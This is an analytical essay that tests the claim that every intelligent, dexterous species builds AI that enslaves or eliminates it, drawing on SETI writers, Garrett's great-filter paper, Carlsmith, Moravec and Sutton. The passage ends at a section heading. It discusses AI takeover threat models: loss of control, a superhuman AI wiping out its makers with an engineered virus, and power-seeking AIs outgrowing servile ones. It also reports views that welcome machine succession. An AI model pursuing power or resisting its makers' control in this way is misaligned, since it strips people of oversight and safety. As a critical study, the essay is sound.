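# Whether every intelligent, tool-making species will build AI that enslaves or eliminates it

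## What the claim says, step by step

The inevitability claim is the speculative thesis that any species combining intelligence with dexterity will, within a few thousand years, build an artificial intelligence (AI) that enslaves or eliminates it. Dexterity means the ability to grasp, shape and assemble materials with hands or any other organ, so the claim covers humans and any toolmakers that may live elsewhere, including ones with tentacles. The claim draws on writing from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for signs of other civilizations, and from people who study the dangers of advanced AI on Earth.

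Nobody seems to have defended the claim in exactly these words, but several writers come close. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) traces the worry back to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that more and more people were becoming slaves to the machines they tended. Dick also quotes MacGowan and Ordway, who wrote in a 1966 book on extraterrestrial intelligence that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata should expect them to dominate it completely. Dick himself expects machines to succeed biological species nearly everywhere, but his argument doesn't require them to enslave or kill anyone. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) does consider elimination in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, where he examines the hypothesis that AI brings down almost all technical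 civilizations before they can settle a second planet. Each of these writers argues for some parts of the claim and assumes others. Garrett, for instance, assumes that AI emerges naturally early in the development of every technical civilization.

### The four steps

Taken apart, the claim is a chain of four steps, each of which presupposes the ones before it.

1. **Industry.** An intelligent, dexterous species comes to make machines with other machines, on an industrial scale.
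2. **Superhuman AI.** An industrial species builds AI more capable than its makers at nearly all mental tasks. (The makers are the biological species that builds the AI. For makers other than humans, "superhuman" means more capable than that species.)
3. **Loss of control.** The makers can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that decide what happens to them.
4. **Enslavement or elimination.** The AI uses that position to subjugate its makers or to wipe them out.

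The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made an argument about our own species in the same conditional form. Its six premises are that, by 2070, (1) powerful AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilization.

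Carlsmith starts from a species that already has industry, so his list has no industry step. He also sets a lower threshold for the AI, which need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. His final premise requires less than enslavement or elimination. If people lived comfortably under machines they did not choose and could not remove, Carlsmith could count that as a catastrophe, but the inevitability claim would be false in their case. Loss of control and enslavement therefore need to be separate steps, because showing that the makers will lose control does not show what the AI will do next.

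A species could also meet a similar end without completing all four steps. In a scenario Garrett describes, rival groups hand military decisions to AI that is not yet superhuman, its speed escalates a conflict beyond what anybody intended, and a nuclear war destroys both the makers and their machines. Whether AI "eliminated" anybody in this case is debatable, but an estimate for the four steps leaves it out because the makers never built a superhuman AI. Carlsmith likewise notes that his conclusion can come true even if some of his premises are false, which makes his total a lower bound.

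### A few thousand years from when?

The time limit means very little without a starting point. The literal wording suggests that it starts when a species first has the necessary intelligence and dexterity. On that reading, humans have already refuted the claim. Dick writes that the size and structure of the human brain have not changed in 100,000 years, and nothing our ancestors built in the first few thousand of those years enslaved or eliminated them.

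Starting the clock later changes the claim. If it starts with recorded history, which Dick puts at about five millennia, humans have used most or all of their time. If it starts with radio or the electronic computer, they have used about a century. Dick counts from a civilization's entry into the electronic computer age when he concludes that biological technological civilization is a passing phase "limited to a few thousand years". He roughly divides the time after that entry into biological intelligence for the first 100 years, hybrids of organism and machine from 100 to 1,000 years, and machine intelligence from then on.

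Other writers measure different periods, which can make them seem to disagree more than they do. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio say that the history of human technological civilization may span only millennia, and that machines may overtake humans in one or two more centuries. Garrett estimates that a technical civilization lasts 100 to 200 years, but he counts only the years in which it communicates by radio. Both figures could fit the same civilization if it lasted a few thousand years and used radio for one or two centuries of that time.

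The version most worth testing measures the deadline from industrialization. The human case does not immediately refute this version, and the deadline is more than ten times as long as humans have had factories. But the version sets no deadline for industrializing, so a species could chip stone for a million years and remain consistent with the claim, provided that it eventually built factories. A species that held off superhuman AI for ten thousand years after industrializing, and then succumbed, would be a counterexample to the claim as worded.

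### What "inevitable" could mean

The word "will" in the claim can be read in at least three ways. On the strict reading, every intelligent, tool-making species builds AI that enslaves or eliminates it. On the near-universal reading, nearly every such species does. On the default reading, any such species does unless the makers of its AI take unusual steps to prevent it.

A single species that escapes the predicted end is enough to refute the strict reading. That species could have controlled a superhuman AI, never built one, or died of a plague before it could build one. This makes the strict reading very hard to defend with probabilities. If each species has a 99% chance of meeting the predicted end, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them meet it is only 37% for a hundred species and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Defending the strict reading therefore requires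 something closer to a law of nature than to a strong tendency.

The same survivor would not refute the other readings. Near-universality allows for exceptions, and the default reading allows for species that took precautions. But if a defender of the default reading labels whatever a survivor did as "unusual steps" after the fact, no survivor could ever count against the claim. Defenders therefore have to say in advance which steps count as unusual.

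In the passage that Dick quotes, MacGowan and Ordway allow a society one way out, which is to keep its automata "distinctly subnormal in intellectual capacity" and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals. This is the default reading with one very demanding exception. Garrett's position is harder to classify. He writes that almost all technical civilizations collapse, which is the near-universal reading, but he also urges humans to regulate AI and settle other planets, which only makes sense if precautions can work. He also doubts that effective regulation is achievable. Perhaps the two readings are nearly the same for him, because precautions could work in principle but almost no civilization takes them.

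### Multiplying the steps

Because the claim needs all four steps, its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{claim}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times P(4 \mid 1,2,3)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that a species builds superhuman AI given that it has industrialized. If all four factors are equal, the totals are as follows.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all four |
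|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 98.7% | 95% |
| 99% | 96% |

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four steps should still see about a one in three chance that the claim is false. Being 95% sure of the whole claim requires being about 98.7% sure of each step. High confidence in some steps can't make up for low confidence in another, because the whole claim can't be more likely than its least likely step. Three steps at 99% and one at 50% give about 49%.

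Carlsmith's figures show how far a total probability can fall even when no single premise looks absurd. In April 2021 he gave 65% to his premise that the relevant AI becomes feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build it, and 40% to safe systems being harder to build. Those three multiply to about 21%, and his last three premises lowered the total to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He called all these numbers unstable and subjective, and they concern one species over half a century, so they are not an estimate of the inevitability claim.

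Carlsmith also warns that multiplying probabilities this way can mislead. People are often reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so each added premise tends to lower the result. If someone splits the four steps into eight and still gives each 90% out of habit, the total drops from 66% to 43%, although nothing about the world has changed.

The other danger is forgetting that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. To judge the loss-of-control step, one has to ask what a species must be like if it has already industrialized and built a superhuman AI. Perhaps it is competitive and bad at restraint. If so, the traits that got it through the earlier steps also make the later ones more likely.

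Suppose, as an extreme case, that all our doubt about the claim is about whether competition always overpowers caution. We are 90% confident that it does, all four steps follow if it does, and none follows if it does not. Each step considered alone then has a 90% chance, and so do all four together. Once the industry step has happened, the other three are certain, so the correct factors are 90%, 100%, 100% and 100%. Multiplying four 90% chances would give 66%, which is too low because it treats the steps as independent. In reality, some doubts affect only one step, such as whether a ruling AI would have any use for slaves, and others affect several. The more doubt the steps have in common, the further the true probability of all four lies above the product of their separate probabilities.

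The same doubt can apply to several species, just as it can apply to several steps. Suppose again that a hundred species each have a 99% chance of the predicted outcome. If the remaining 1% reflects luck that varies from planet to planet, the chance that all hundred meet that outcome is the 37% given earlier. If it reflects our uncertainty about a law that governs all of them, the chance is 99%. So "99% likely" could mean a frequency among species or a degree of confidence in a theory, and only the second supports the strict reading.

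### Rare species and a silent sky

The claim is about what happens to intelligent, dexterous species once they exist, not how many there are. It could be true even if humans were the only such species in the galaxy, just as a rare disease can be fatal to everyone who catches it. But if intelligence is rare, there are fewer cases anyone could check. Even so, much of the writing on the subject comes from people who wonder about other civilizations, and they rely on three ideas.

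The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1950 asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos where everybody was. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) defines it as the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is probable elsewhere and the apparently lifeless universe we observe. That expectation rests on the number of stars and on time, since by a simple estimate an advanced civilization could have reached every part of the galaxy in much less than the galaxy's age.

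The Drake equation is a way of estimating how many civilizations in our galaxy are detectable at present. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting at the Green Bank observatory in West Virginia:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of suitable stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction of them with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets in each such system. Life appears on a fraction $f_l$ of habitable planets, intelligence emerges on a fraction $f_i$ of those with life, and a fraction $f_c$ of intelligent species develop detectable technology. $L$ is the average number of years for which a civilization produces detectable signs. Drake compared the calculation to working out a university's enrollment by multiplying the number of students who enter each year by the number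 of years they stay, a comparison Seth Shostak repeats in the SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation*. The inevitability claim does not cover the factors before $f_c$. Its industry step resembles $f_c$, and its remaining steps bear on $L$, although $L$ counts signs from a civilization's machines as well as from their makers.

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all matter from giving rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) lists nine steps to such a civilization, from the right kind of star system through single-celled life, sex and "tool-using animals with big brains" to humanity's present state and finally an explosion of colonization. Hanson argued that at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Where Are They?* (2008) describes the filter as a probability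 barrier that may lie behind humanity, in some very unlikely event of early evolution, or ahead of it.

The inevitability claim concerns only what comes after Hanson's tool-using animals, so anyone who proposes AI as the filter places it late in the sequence. They also need the near-universal reading in a severe form. Bostrom says a future filter would have to destroy virtually all advanced civilizations, and Sandberg and colleagues note that if "only 99%" of them annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. Ten out of a thousand civilizations would be left, and Bostrom thinks one that wants to expand is enough to fill a galaxy.

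## The case that AI dominates or destroys every species that builds it

MacGowan and Ordway (1966) wrote in *Intelligence in the universe* that a biological society that develops highly intelligent automata "must resign itself to being completely dominated and controlled by automata". As Dick points out, the study of AI was still rudimentary at the time, so the statement rested more on a view of what thinking is than on anything computers had done.

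According to *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), the aerospace computer scientist Roger MacGowan held that a life-form anywhere in the universe counts as intelligent if it performs five functions. It takes in information about events around it (input), keeps some of that information (storage), compares new information with what it has stored (deduction), revises its stored generalizations in light of experience (induction), and acts on the result (output). None of these functions requires neurons, so a machine that performs all five would be thinking in the same sense as an animal.

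MacGowan and his co-author Frederick Ordway drew that conclusion without hesitation. They asserted that a general-purpose digital computer "can think in every sense of the word", whichever definition of thinking one picks, as long as it is explicit. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted their sentence in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). The proviso amused him, because he thought there must be almost as many definitions of thinking as thinkers, but he agreed that machines would one day outthink people.

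Thinking machines don't have to rule anyone, though, so the argument needs two more premises, which writers of the period and later supplied. One is that machine intelligence won't stop at the level of its makers. Clarke quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as humans and then stop. Clarke expected a chain reaction in which machines rapidly improved themselves.

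The other premise is that the more intelligent party ends up in charge. Dick gives the example of *Homo sapiens*, which he says outcompeted the other hominid species and came to dominate the planet because of its larger brain. Clarke made the same point in response to the statistician I. J. Good. Good had compared building an ultraintelligent machine to playing with fire, and added that fire had helped humans keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that humans may be in the position of the other animals when the machine arrives.

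These comparisons make domination plausible, but they leave out that an AI's makers have some say in what it will want. No other hominid designed *Homo sapiens* or had any such say. Whether the makers can use this power well is the main question about loss of control. In MacGowan and Ordway's account, they could use it only to make the machines stupid.

### The one escape

MacGowan and Ordway's escape requires both keeping the machines dull and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories. The second precaution is presumably needed because a dull machine that learns may not stay dull. On MacGowan's list, induction is the function that lets a thinker rewrite its own generalizations, and it works on whatever the thinker has stored, so clearing a machine's memory returns it to where it started.

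A society that followed this advice would give up the machines it most wanted. Good believed that the survival of civilization might depend on building ultraintelligent machines, because they could solve problems their makers could not. He called the first one the last invention that humans need make. A machine less intelligent than its makers could still calculate quickly and work without tiring, but it would probably not cure a disease that had baffled them for centuries.

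Regular wiping would also destroy valuable experience, even with modest machines. A hospital that replaced all its doctors with new graduates every few years would still function, but none of its doctors would ever have twenty years of experience.

Rivalry makes both drawbacks worse. Dick's proposed Intelligence Principle holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that passes up the chance endangers itself, he writes, because others will take it. If nine nations wipe their machines on schedule and a tenth lets its machines keep learning, the tenth gains an advantage in trade and war, and the other nine have a reason to stop wiping theirs.

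A society would also have to keep up the precaution indefinitely. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody lets a machine grow too clever, the chance of at least one lapse over 3,000 years is about 95%. This is probably the best reason for attaching a deadline of a few thousand years to the claim, since a society might keep up an expensive discipline for one century but not for thirty centuries. However, the argument assumes that the yearly risk never falls and that a single lapse is fatal. A society might catch a machine that had become slightly too clever, switch it off and tighten its rules.

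These arguments show that the escape would require sacrifices, not that it is impossible. The Intelligence Principle doesn't prove it impossible either, because Dick presents the principle as an extrapolation from current trends and says that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve. He grants that other forecasters of machine succession may have underestimated the moral and ethical restraints on technology. He expects those restraints to weaken over the long term, but he bases this expectation on the same principle.

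### Garrett's argument

Unlike MacGowan and Ordway, who state a general rule, Garrett describes a sequence of events. He assumes that technical civilizations naturally develop AI and later superhuman AI (which he calls artificial superintelligence), then describes what happens to those civilizations.

The danger begins before AI becomes superhuman, because groups within the civilization compete and each is likely to turn AI into a weapon to outdo the others. This is the route to the accidental nuclear war described earlier, which destroys both the makers and their machines. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett says there is already evidence that people willingly give up control to capable systems, because the systems do useful tasks much faster without human intervention. Governments are reluctant to regulate military AI because they want the strategic advantage. Fear of being slower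 than its rivals is enough to make each group hand over power to AI, even if nobody wants a machine takeover.

A civilization that survives this period then builds superhuman AI. Garrett expects such systems to evolve too fast for traditional oversight to keep up, with consequences that are unlikely to match the interests or ethics of biological beings. Early AI may need a biological civilization to keep it running, but he finds it hard to imagine that superhuman AI would. Because its makers take up energy and space, an AI focused on computational efficiency might see them as a nuisance. It could eliminate them quickly, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

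He also doubts that the makers could stay useful by merging with their machines, perhaps through brain-computer implants. The makers might benefit, but the AI would take on a partner that thinks slowly, needs constant maintenance, ages fast and breaks easily in harsh environments.

The last part of the argument is a race. A civilization spread over several planets might survive all this, but Garrett thinks the AI arrives first. Developing AI is largely a matter of computation and information, and more data and processing power speed it up. In theory, AI can also improve itself almost without physical constraints. Settling another planet means contending with limits on energy and materials, an environment hostile to bodies, and unsolved problems of medicine, behavior, logistics and government. He notes predictions that AI will surpass humans within a few decades, and he thinks that a self-sustaining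 settlement beyond Earth may take many decades, possibly centuries. In The Conversation he puts the time between humanity's first ability to exchange signals with the stars and the arrival of superhuman AI at about 80 years, from 1960 to 2040. The makers would have to settle a second world within a similar period, and he expects nearly all of them to fail. (He also feeds the resulting short lifetimes into the Drake equation.)

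Garrett calls it ironic that AI is likely to be a key tool in achieving the breakthroughs that settling other worlds requires. If so, the race is harder to win, because postponing AI until other worlds are settled would also slow settlement. The quickest way for a civilization to reach safety would be to build more of the AI that threatens it.

Garrett's reasons for expecting AI to come before settlement of a second world are less tied to Earth than they may seem, since any species can probably revise a program faster than it can test a spacecraft on a voyage that takes months. But the time between the two achievements could vary a great deal. A species whose planet had weak gravity and a habitable neighbor in close orbit might settle that neighbor with fairly simple rockets, long before it built dangerous AI. Garrett expects every emerging technical civilization to follow the human pattern,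 but humanity is his only example, and the pattern isn't complete there yet.

### What they argue for and what they assume

The two accounts cover different parts of the four-step chain.

| Step | MacGowan and Ordway | Garrett |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Taken for granted: the statement starts with a society that is already developing automata | Assumed: he starts with technical civilizations |
| Superhuman AI | A condition: the statement covers only societies that build highly intelligent automata | Assumed: AI emerges "as a natural development" |
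| Loss of control | Asserted for every society that does not use the escape | Argued from the speed of AI, rivalry between groups and weak regulation |
| Enslavement or elimination | Domination asserted, with no mention of killing | Elimination argued to be possible, with no mention of slavery |

Neither account gives much reason to believe that an industrial species must build superhuman AI. MacGowan and Ordway don't need one, because their rule begins with "any society which" and so applies only to societies that build it. The rule could be true even if half of all industrial species never built such machines, but the inevitability claim would then be false. Garrett does need a reason, since he wants to explain why nearly all technical civilizations disappear. Paul Gilster summarizes Garrett's assumption in *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), on his space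 blog Centauri Dreams: if humans can produce AI and begin the process that leads to superhuman AI, other civilizations could do the same. That inference is reasonable, but it shows only that other civilizations could build superhuman AI, and Garrett's conclusion requires that they will.

The last row of the table shows a different problem, which is that the domination account and Garrett's account can't simply be added together to make a stronger case. Domination, which is close to what worried Samuel Butler, suggests an AI that keeps its makers around and controls them. Garrett's AI gets rid of its makers because it has no use for them, so it would have no use for them as slaves either. An AI might conceivably exploit its makers first and discard them later, though.

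Garrett's step from "no use" to "eliminates" is also the weakest part of his argument. People have no use for most species of beetle but haven't tried to exterminate them. For his argument to work, the makers must be in the way as well as useless, which is why he mentions their demands for energy and space. Even then, he says only that an AI would "potentially" see them as a nuisance. One reader who commented on Gilster's post complained that Garrett had assumed his conclusion and fitted the reasoning to it, and saw no sense in a superhuman AI destroying civilization. The complaint goes too far, because competition for resources might give some AIs a motive, but Garrett doesn't show that nearly all of them would have one.

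### Would settling other planets help?

Garrett argues for settling other planets because a single disaster can kill everybody as long as makers and machines share one world. Once the makers live on several worlds, he writes, the threats are "no longer so stringent". If one settlement fell, the others could survive and learn from its mistakes. The makers could also study advanced AI at remote outposts without immediately risking everyone.

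The strength of this argument depends on whether the AI can spread to other worlds. Suppose each inhabited world has a 10% chance of producing an AI that kills everyone it can reach.

- With one world, the chance of extinction is 10%.
- With three worlds that no hostile AI can cross between, and with independent luck on each, it is 0.1%.
- With three worlds that a hostile AI can cross between, one failure anywhere is enough, and the chance rises to about 27%.

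If AI can travel between worlds, having more worlds to test it on increases the risk, because an experiment could go wrong on any of them.

Garrett's own premises suggest that AI can travel through space. He says that a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy, despite long travel times and a harsh interstellar environment. He mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a program to send very light electronic probes toward the nearest star, and thinks the probes could carry AI components. He also says that settlement is slow largely because biological bodies are hard to move and keep alive in space. Another reader of Centauri Dreams argued that if people can work out how to reach a space colony, superintelligent AIs will get there first, because machines don't have to limit their acceleration to what a body can stand.

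Distance would still help in some cases. A nuclear war on one planet doesn't spread to the next by itself, and neither does a virus unless a ship carries it. Even a hostile superhuman AI might not pursue distant settlers. If it removed its makers to take the energy and space they were using, settlers on a distant moon could be safe until it expanded there too. But settlement protects best against disasters that don't require superhuman AI, such as the accidental war, and much less against the outcome that the inevitability claim predicts.

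The mobility of machines also makes it harder for Garrett to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. Gilster points out that the window of 100 to 200 years may apply to the biological civilization, but the machines that replace it should explore space, and their activities should be visible. Garrett takes the absence of civilizations that span star systems or galaxies as further support for a filter. That explanation works only if the machines perish along with their makers. The accidental war would destroy both, and so might a conflict between rival AI systems, which he describes in The Conversation. But an AI that eliminated its makers without a war and had no rivals would have no obvious reason to die.

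### Inevitable, or only likely?

Garrett thinks collapse is likely without effective regulation, but not inevitable. In his paper, he examines whether AI "could" act as a filter, and he concludes only that the pattern "raises questions about the inevitability" of such calamities. In The Conversation, he is more hopeful and writes that our actions now could determine whether humans become an enduring interstellar civilization or succumb to their own creations.

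But he expects regulation to be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". Nations have different cultures, economies and priorities, so they will struggle to agree on rules. If they do agree, some will be tempted to cheat. Advances in AI are likely to outpace the rules, and the research community is too large and scattered for anyone to easily check who is complying. He adds in The Conversation that rogue organizations would be difficult to rein in even if every country obeyed.

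Garrett also thinks it probable that all technical civilizations will badly misjudge the effects of AI, because the technology changes faster than anything in their experience. This may be his best reason for extending the argument beyond Earth, since every species, peaceful or quarrelsome, first meets superhuman AI without having seen what it did to anyone else. Gilster objects to the word "probable", which he thinks reflects a human outlook, and considers Garrett too pessimistic. The reasoning also has a gap, because a species that misjudges AI could just as well overestimate the danger and ban it for thousands of years.

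The other obstacles depend more on what humans happen to be like. A species with a single planetary government would not have to negotiate a treaty or stop rival states from cheating on it. But it would still have to write rules as fast as its engineers made progress and catch the engineers who ignored them.

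## The case that machine succession is universal and no disaster

Dick expects superhuman AI to continue civilizations in another form, whereas Garrett expects it to end most of them. In a 2003 paper, Dick proposed that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is artificial because biological species built thinking machines that far outlasted them. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton predict a similar change on Earth, and both welcome it.

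In this debate, succession means that the leading role passes from a biological species to its machines. This could happen by force, by consent, or too gradually to date. If succession is nearly universal and usually peaceful, the first three steps of the inevitability claim could be true while the fourth is false.

### Dick's three premises

Dick starts by estimating how old the oldest civilizations could be. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and he assumes that the first stars like the Sun formed within about a billion years. Going by Earth's history, he allows another five billion years for intelligence to evolve. By this estimate, the first intelligent species could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our own galaxy four to five billion years ago.

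Dick's second premise is that a technological civilization lasts more than 100 years and probably much longer. Humanity, the only known example, shows only that a century is possible. To argue for longer lifetimes, Dick notes that human civilization as a whole has lasted five millennia, although particular civilizations have fallen many times, and he thinks some corner of it would survive even a nuclear world war. Impacts from space that could bring it down happen about once in 300,000 years, and mass extinctions happen tens of millions of years apart. A species that learned to survive those as well could last for billions of years. Garrett would reject this premise. Dick remarks that AI may be critical to how long civilizations last, but the dangers he discusses are wars, impacts and exploding stars.

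The third premise is that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a noticeably different mind, whereas culture can transform a civilization in thousands. An old species would therefore have had time to build a much better brain long before it evolved one. Dick's rough timetable, described earlier, rests on this premise, and he uses the timetable to predict how well SETI could work at each stage.

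| Years since the computer age began | Leading intelligence | Consequence for SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but at a level comparable to ours, so radio contact is possible |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrids of machine and organism | Searches need hybrid techniques |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Direct radio contact is unlikely |

Dick's timetable is the nearest published source for the "few thousand years" in the inevitability claim. He cites forecasters such as Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, who expected machines to match humans within decades or a century. He allows much more time than they did, but doesn't calculate his figures. He is also imprecise, writing first that the transition may come after "a few hundred or a few thousand years" and then that it is almost certain after 1,000. His timetable dates only the point at which machines take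 the leading role, not any harm to their makers.

Dick also estimates that only one civilization in a million is biological, dividing a biological phase of about a thousand years by a total lifetime of a billion. The result depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. If civilizations lasted 10,000 years in total, one in ten would be biological at any given time.

Even if machines filled the galaxy, we could infer little from that about the fate of a typical species. Suppose that 99 species out of 100 never build superhuman AI and die out after 10,000 years, while the hundredth builds machines that last a billion years. The 99 biological civilizations would last about a million years in total, a thousandth as long as the mach​ines. If species arise at a steady rate, an astronomer who surveyed the galaxy at a random moment would therefore find about a thousand machine civilizations for every biological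 one. Dick would then be right about the universe, although the inevitability claim would be wrong about 99% of species.

### Law, tendency or competition?

Dick needs the Intelligence Principle to extend his claim from some species to nearly all. No accepted theory supports the principle, which is a bigger problem for him than for someone making predictions about humans, because he applies it to cultures nobody has observed.

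Dick describes two broad models of cultural change that social scientists have proposed. In the model named after Herbert Spencer, societies climb through well-defined stages from simple to complex, and most social scientists now consider this too simplistic. In Darwinian models, change has no particular direction. Dick calls his principle a hybrid because it has no fixed stages but does have a direction, toward greater intelligence. He defends this direction by arguing that minds govern cultural change and pursue goals. But minds pursue many goals, and he merely asserts that no other driving force can be as strong as intelligence.

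Dick's wording of the principle allows exceptions, so it is not a law. He writes that any society with the opportunity to increase its intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril", and a society could ignore that warning.

Refusing to build thinking machines is dangerous mostly because rivals may build them. A species with a single government and no neighbors might therefore refuse and suffer nothing worse than slower medical progress. The principle then mostly restates the familiar fact that those who turn down an advantage tend to lose to competitors who accept it, which is often true but applies only if some competitor does accept it.

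Humans have already passed up one way to raise intelligence. People have bred animals for useful traits for thousands of years, yet no society has kept up a program of breeding humans for intelligence, and most people find the idea repugnant. Dick could reply that such a program takes generations to produce benefits, so countries that didn't try it lost nothing to their rivals, whereas AI can produce benefits within years. I think that's a fair reply, but it makes the principle depend on how large the benefits are and how quickly they come.

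A strong tendency of this kind could still lead to machines succeeding most species within a few thousand years, which is enough for Dick's argument. It would not support the stricter claim that succession is inevitable for every species.

Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, uses the principle as a guide to every alien civilization, but he admits that a culture might reject the postbiological phase for religious or philosophical reasons. He therefore adds survival as a motive. He argues that every planet faces catastrophes, so a species that wants to last has to leave home, and that it will send thinking machines because space is lethal to living tissue. This gives even a peaceful, united species a reason to build AI. However, his machines are probes that pursue goals their makers programmed, and a species can send them out without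 giving up control at home.

### Moravec's mind children

Dick took much of his picture of the transition from Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, whose *Mind Children* (1988) described the rise of intelligent machines as a genetic takeover. Humans inherit information through their genes and through a culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. That culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of the work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job".

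Machines don't have to be hostile to replace their makers. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, Moravec granted that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He was less alarmed by this than many others because he regarded the machines as humanity's progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". He advised humans to give them every advantage and to bow out when they could no longer contribute.

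Before that, he thought, people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement. In the plan he set out in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), robots take over all productive work, governments tax the robot companies, and the public receives the money as a pension. The retirement age gradually falls toward birth, until most people live on the pension all their lives. Humans keep the vote and never extend it to robots. Engineers build obedience to the law into each company's motives, and the companies jointly suppress any that goes rogue. People may become machines, but they give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth in return for a severance payment to set them up in space.

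This plan protects the people on Earth only for a while. In space, machines and former humans compete without taxes or human customers to restrain them, and they develop faster than anything on Earth. An entity that falls behind "is likely to be eaten", meaning that a neighbor reorganizes its matter, energy and useful thoughts for other goals. Moravec thought this might be the routine fate of humans who stayed on Earth too long before converting.

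Someone who converts willingly joins the successors, but a faster neighbor that absorbs a person without consent has eliminated that person, whatever the neighbor's ancestry. The long-run future Moravec describes, which he places in 2100 and beyond, therefore includes some of what the inevitability claim predicts, and it could easily arrive before the claim's deadline.

Moravec's predicted dates have slipped, as he acknowledged in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. In 1978 he thought a crash program might achieve humanlike performance in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected it in forty years, and in 1998 he expected it in another forty years, but on cheaper computers. Delays of this size hardly matter to a claim that allows a few thousand years.

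### Sutton's four premises

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the rewards that follow its actions. He gave a more explicit argument for succession in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025). It has four premises:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
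2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He says the outcome could be good or bad.

Because Sutton includes augmented humans, his conclusion is easier to defend but gives less support to the inevitability claim. He would be right if people with enhanced minds ended up in charge, even if no AI had ruled or killed anybody.

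His first premise is also specific to humans. Another species might have had a single government throughout its recorded history. Even for humans, the premise is partly a matter of choice, since nobody would need to resist a unified policy if one were impossible. Sutton wants the premise to remain true. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he urges people to resist calls for centralized control of AI because central authorities could abuse their power.

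The second and third premises resemble what Minsky and Clarke expected in the 1960s. The fourth has to turn machine intelligence into machine rule.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Comparisons between species support Sutton. Humans dominate chimpanzees despite being no stronger, and Dick's example of the extinct hominids is further evidence. Within a species, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. Brilliant physicists seldom govern countries. Sutton himself remarks that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation-states, and it would be surprising if the few who do were the most intelligent.

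One reason for the difference is that intelligence helps an agent achieve goals but doesn't determine whose goals they are. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* made this point and concluded that "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Moravec's pension plan depends on such servants. He argued that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination to overcome inherited motives, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys the role. He pointed to the worker castes of social insects as evidence that willing servants are possible.

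A very intelligent machine might therefore never seek power, and Rees and Livio consider machines that have no urge to expand. Sutton's best defense is the phrase "over time", because a few machines that do seek power could eventually outgrow the rest. Suppose AIs content to serve hold 99.9% of all resources and AIs that seek more hold the other 0.1%. If the seekers' holdings grow by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, they will own half of all resources after about 700 years. At 5% a year, it will take about 140 years.

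Both periods are well within a few thousand years, and Moravec expected this kind of selection to shape the machines in space. But the calculation assumes that nobody intervenes for centuries. On Earth, his plan relies on companies to intervene whenever one of them misbehaves, so the fourth premise holds only if this policing eventually fails.

Gaining power also doesn't have to involve killing anyone. At a University of Toronto event in 2023, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton that history has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton agreed and said he wanted approaches that avoid dominance. But Agüera y Arcas's claim understates the harm smarter beings have done. Humans and the animals they brought with them wiped out the dodo, even though nobody planned it.

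### Did the makers agree to it?

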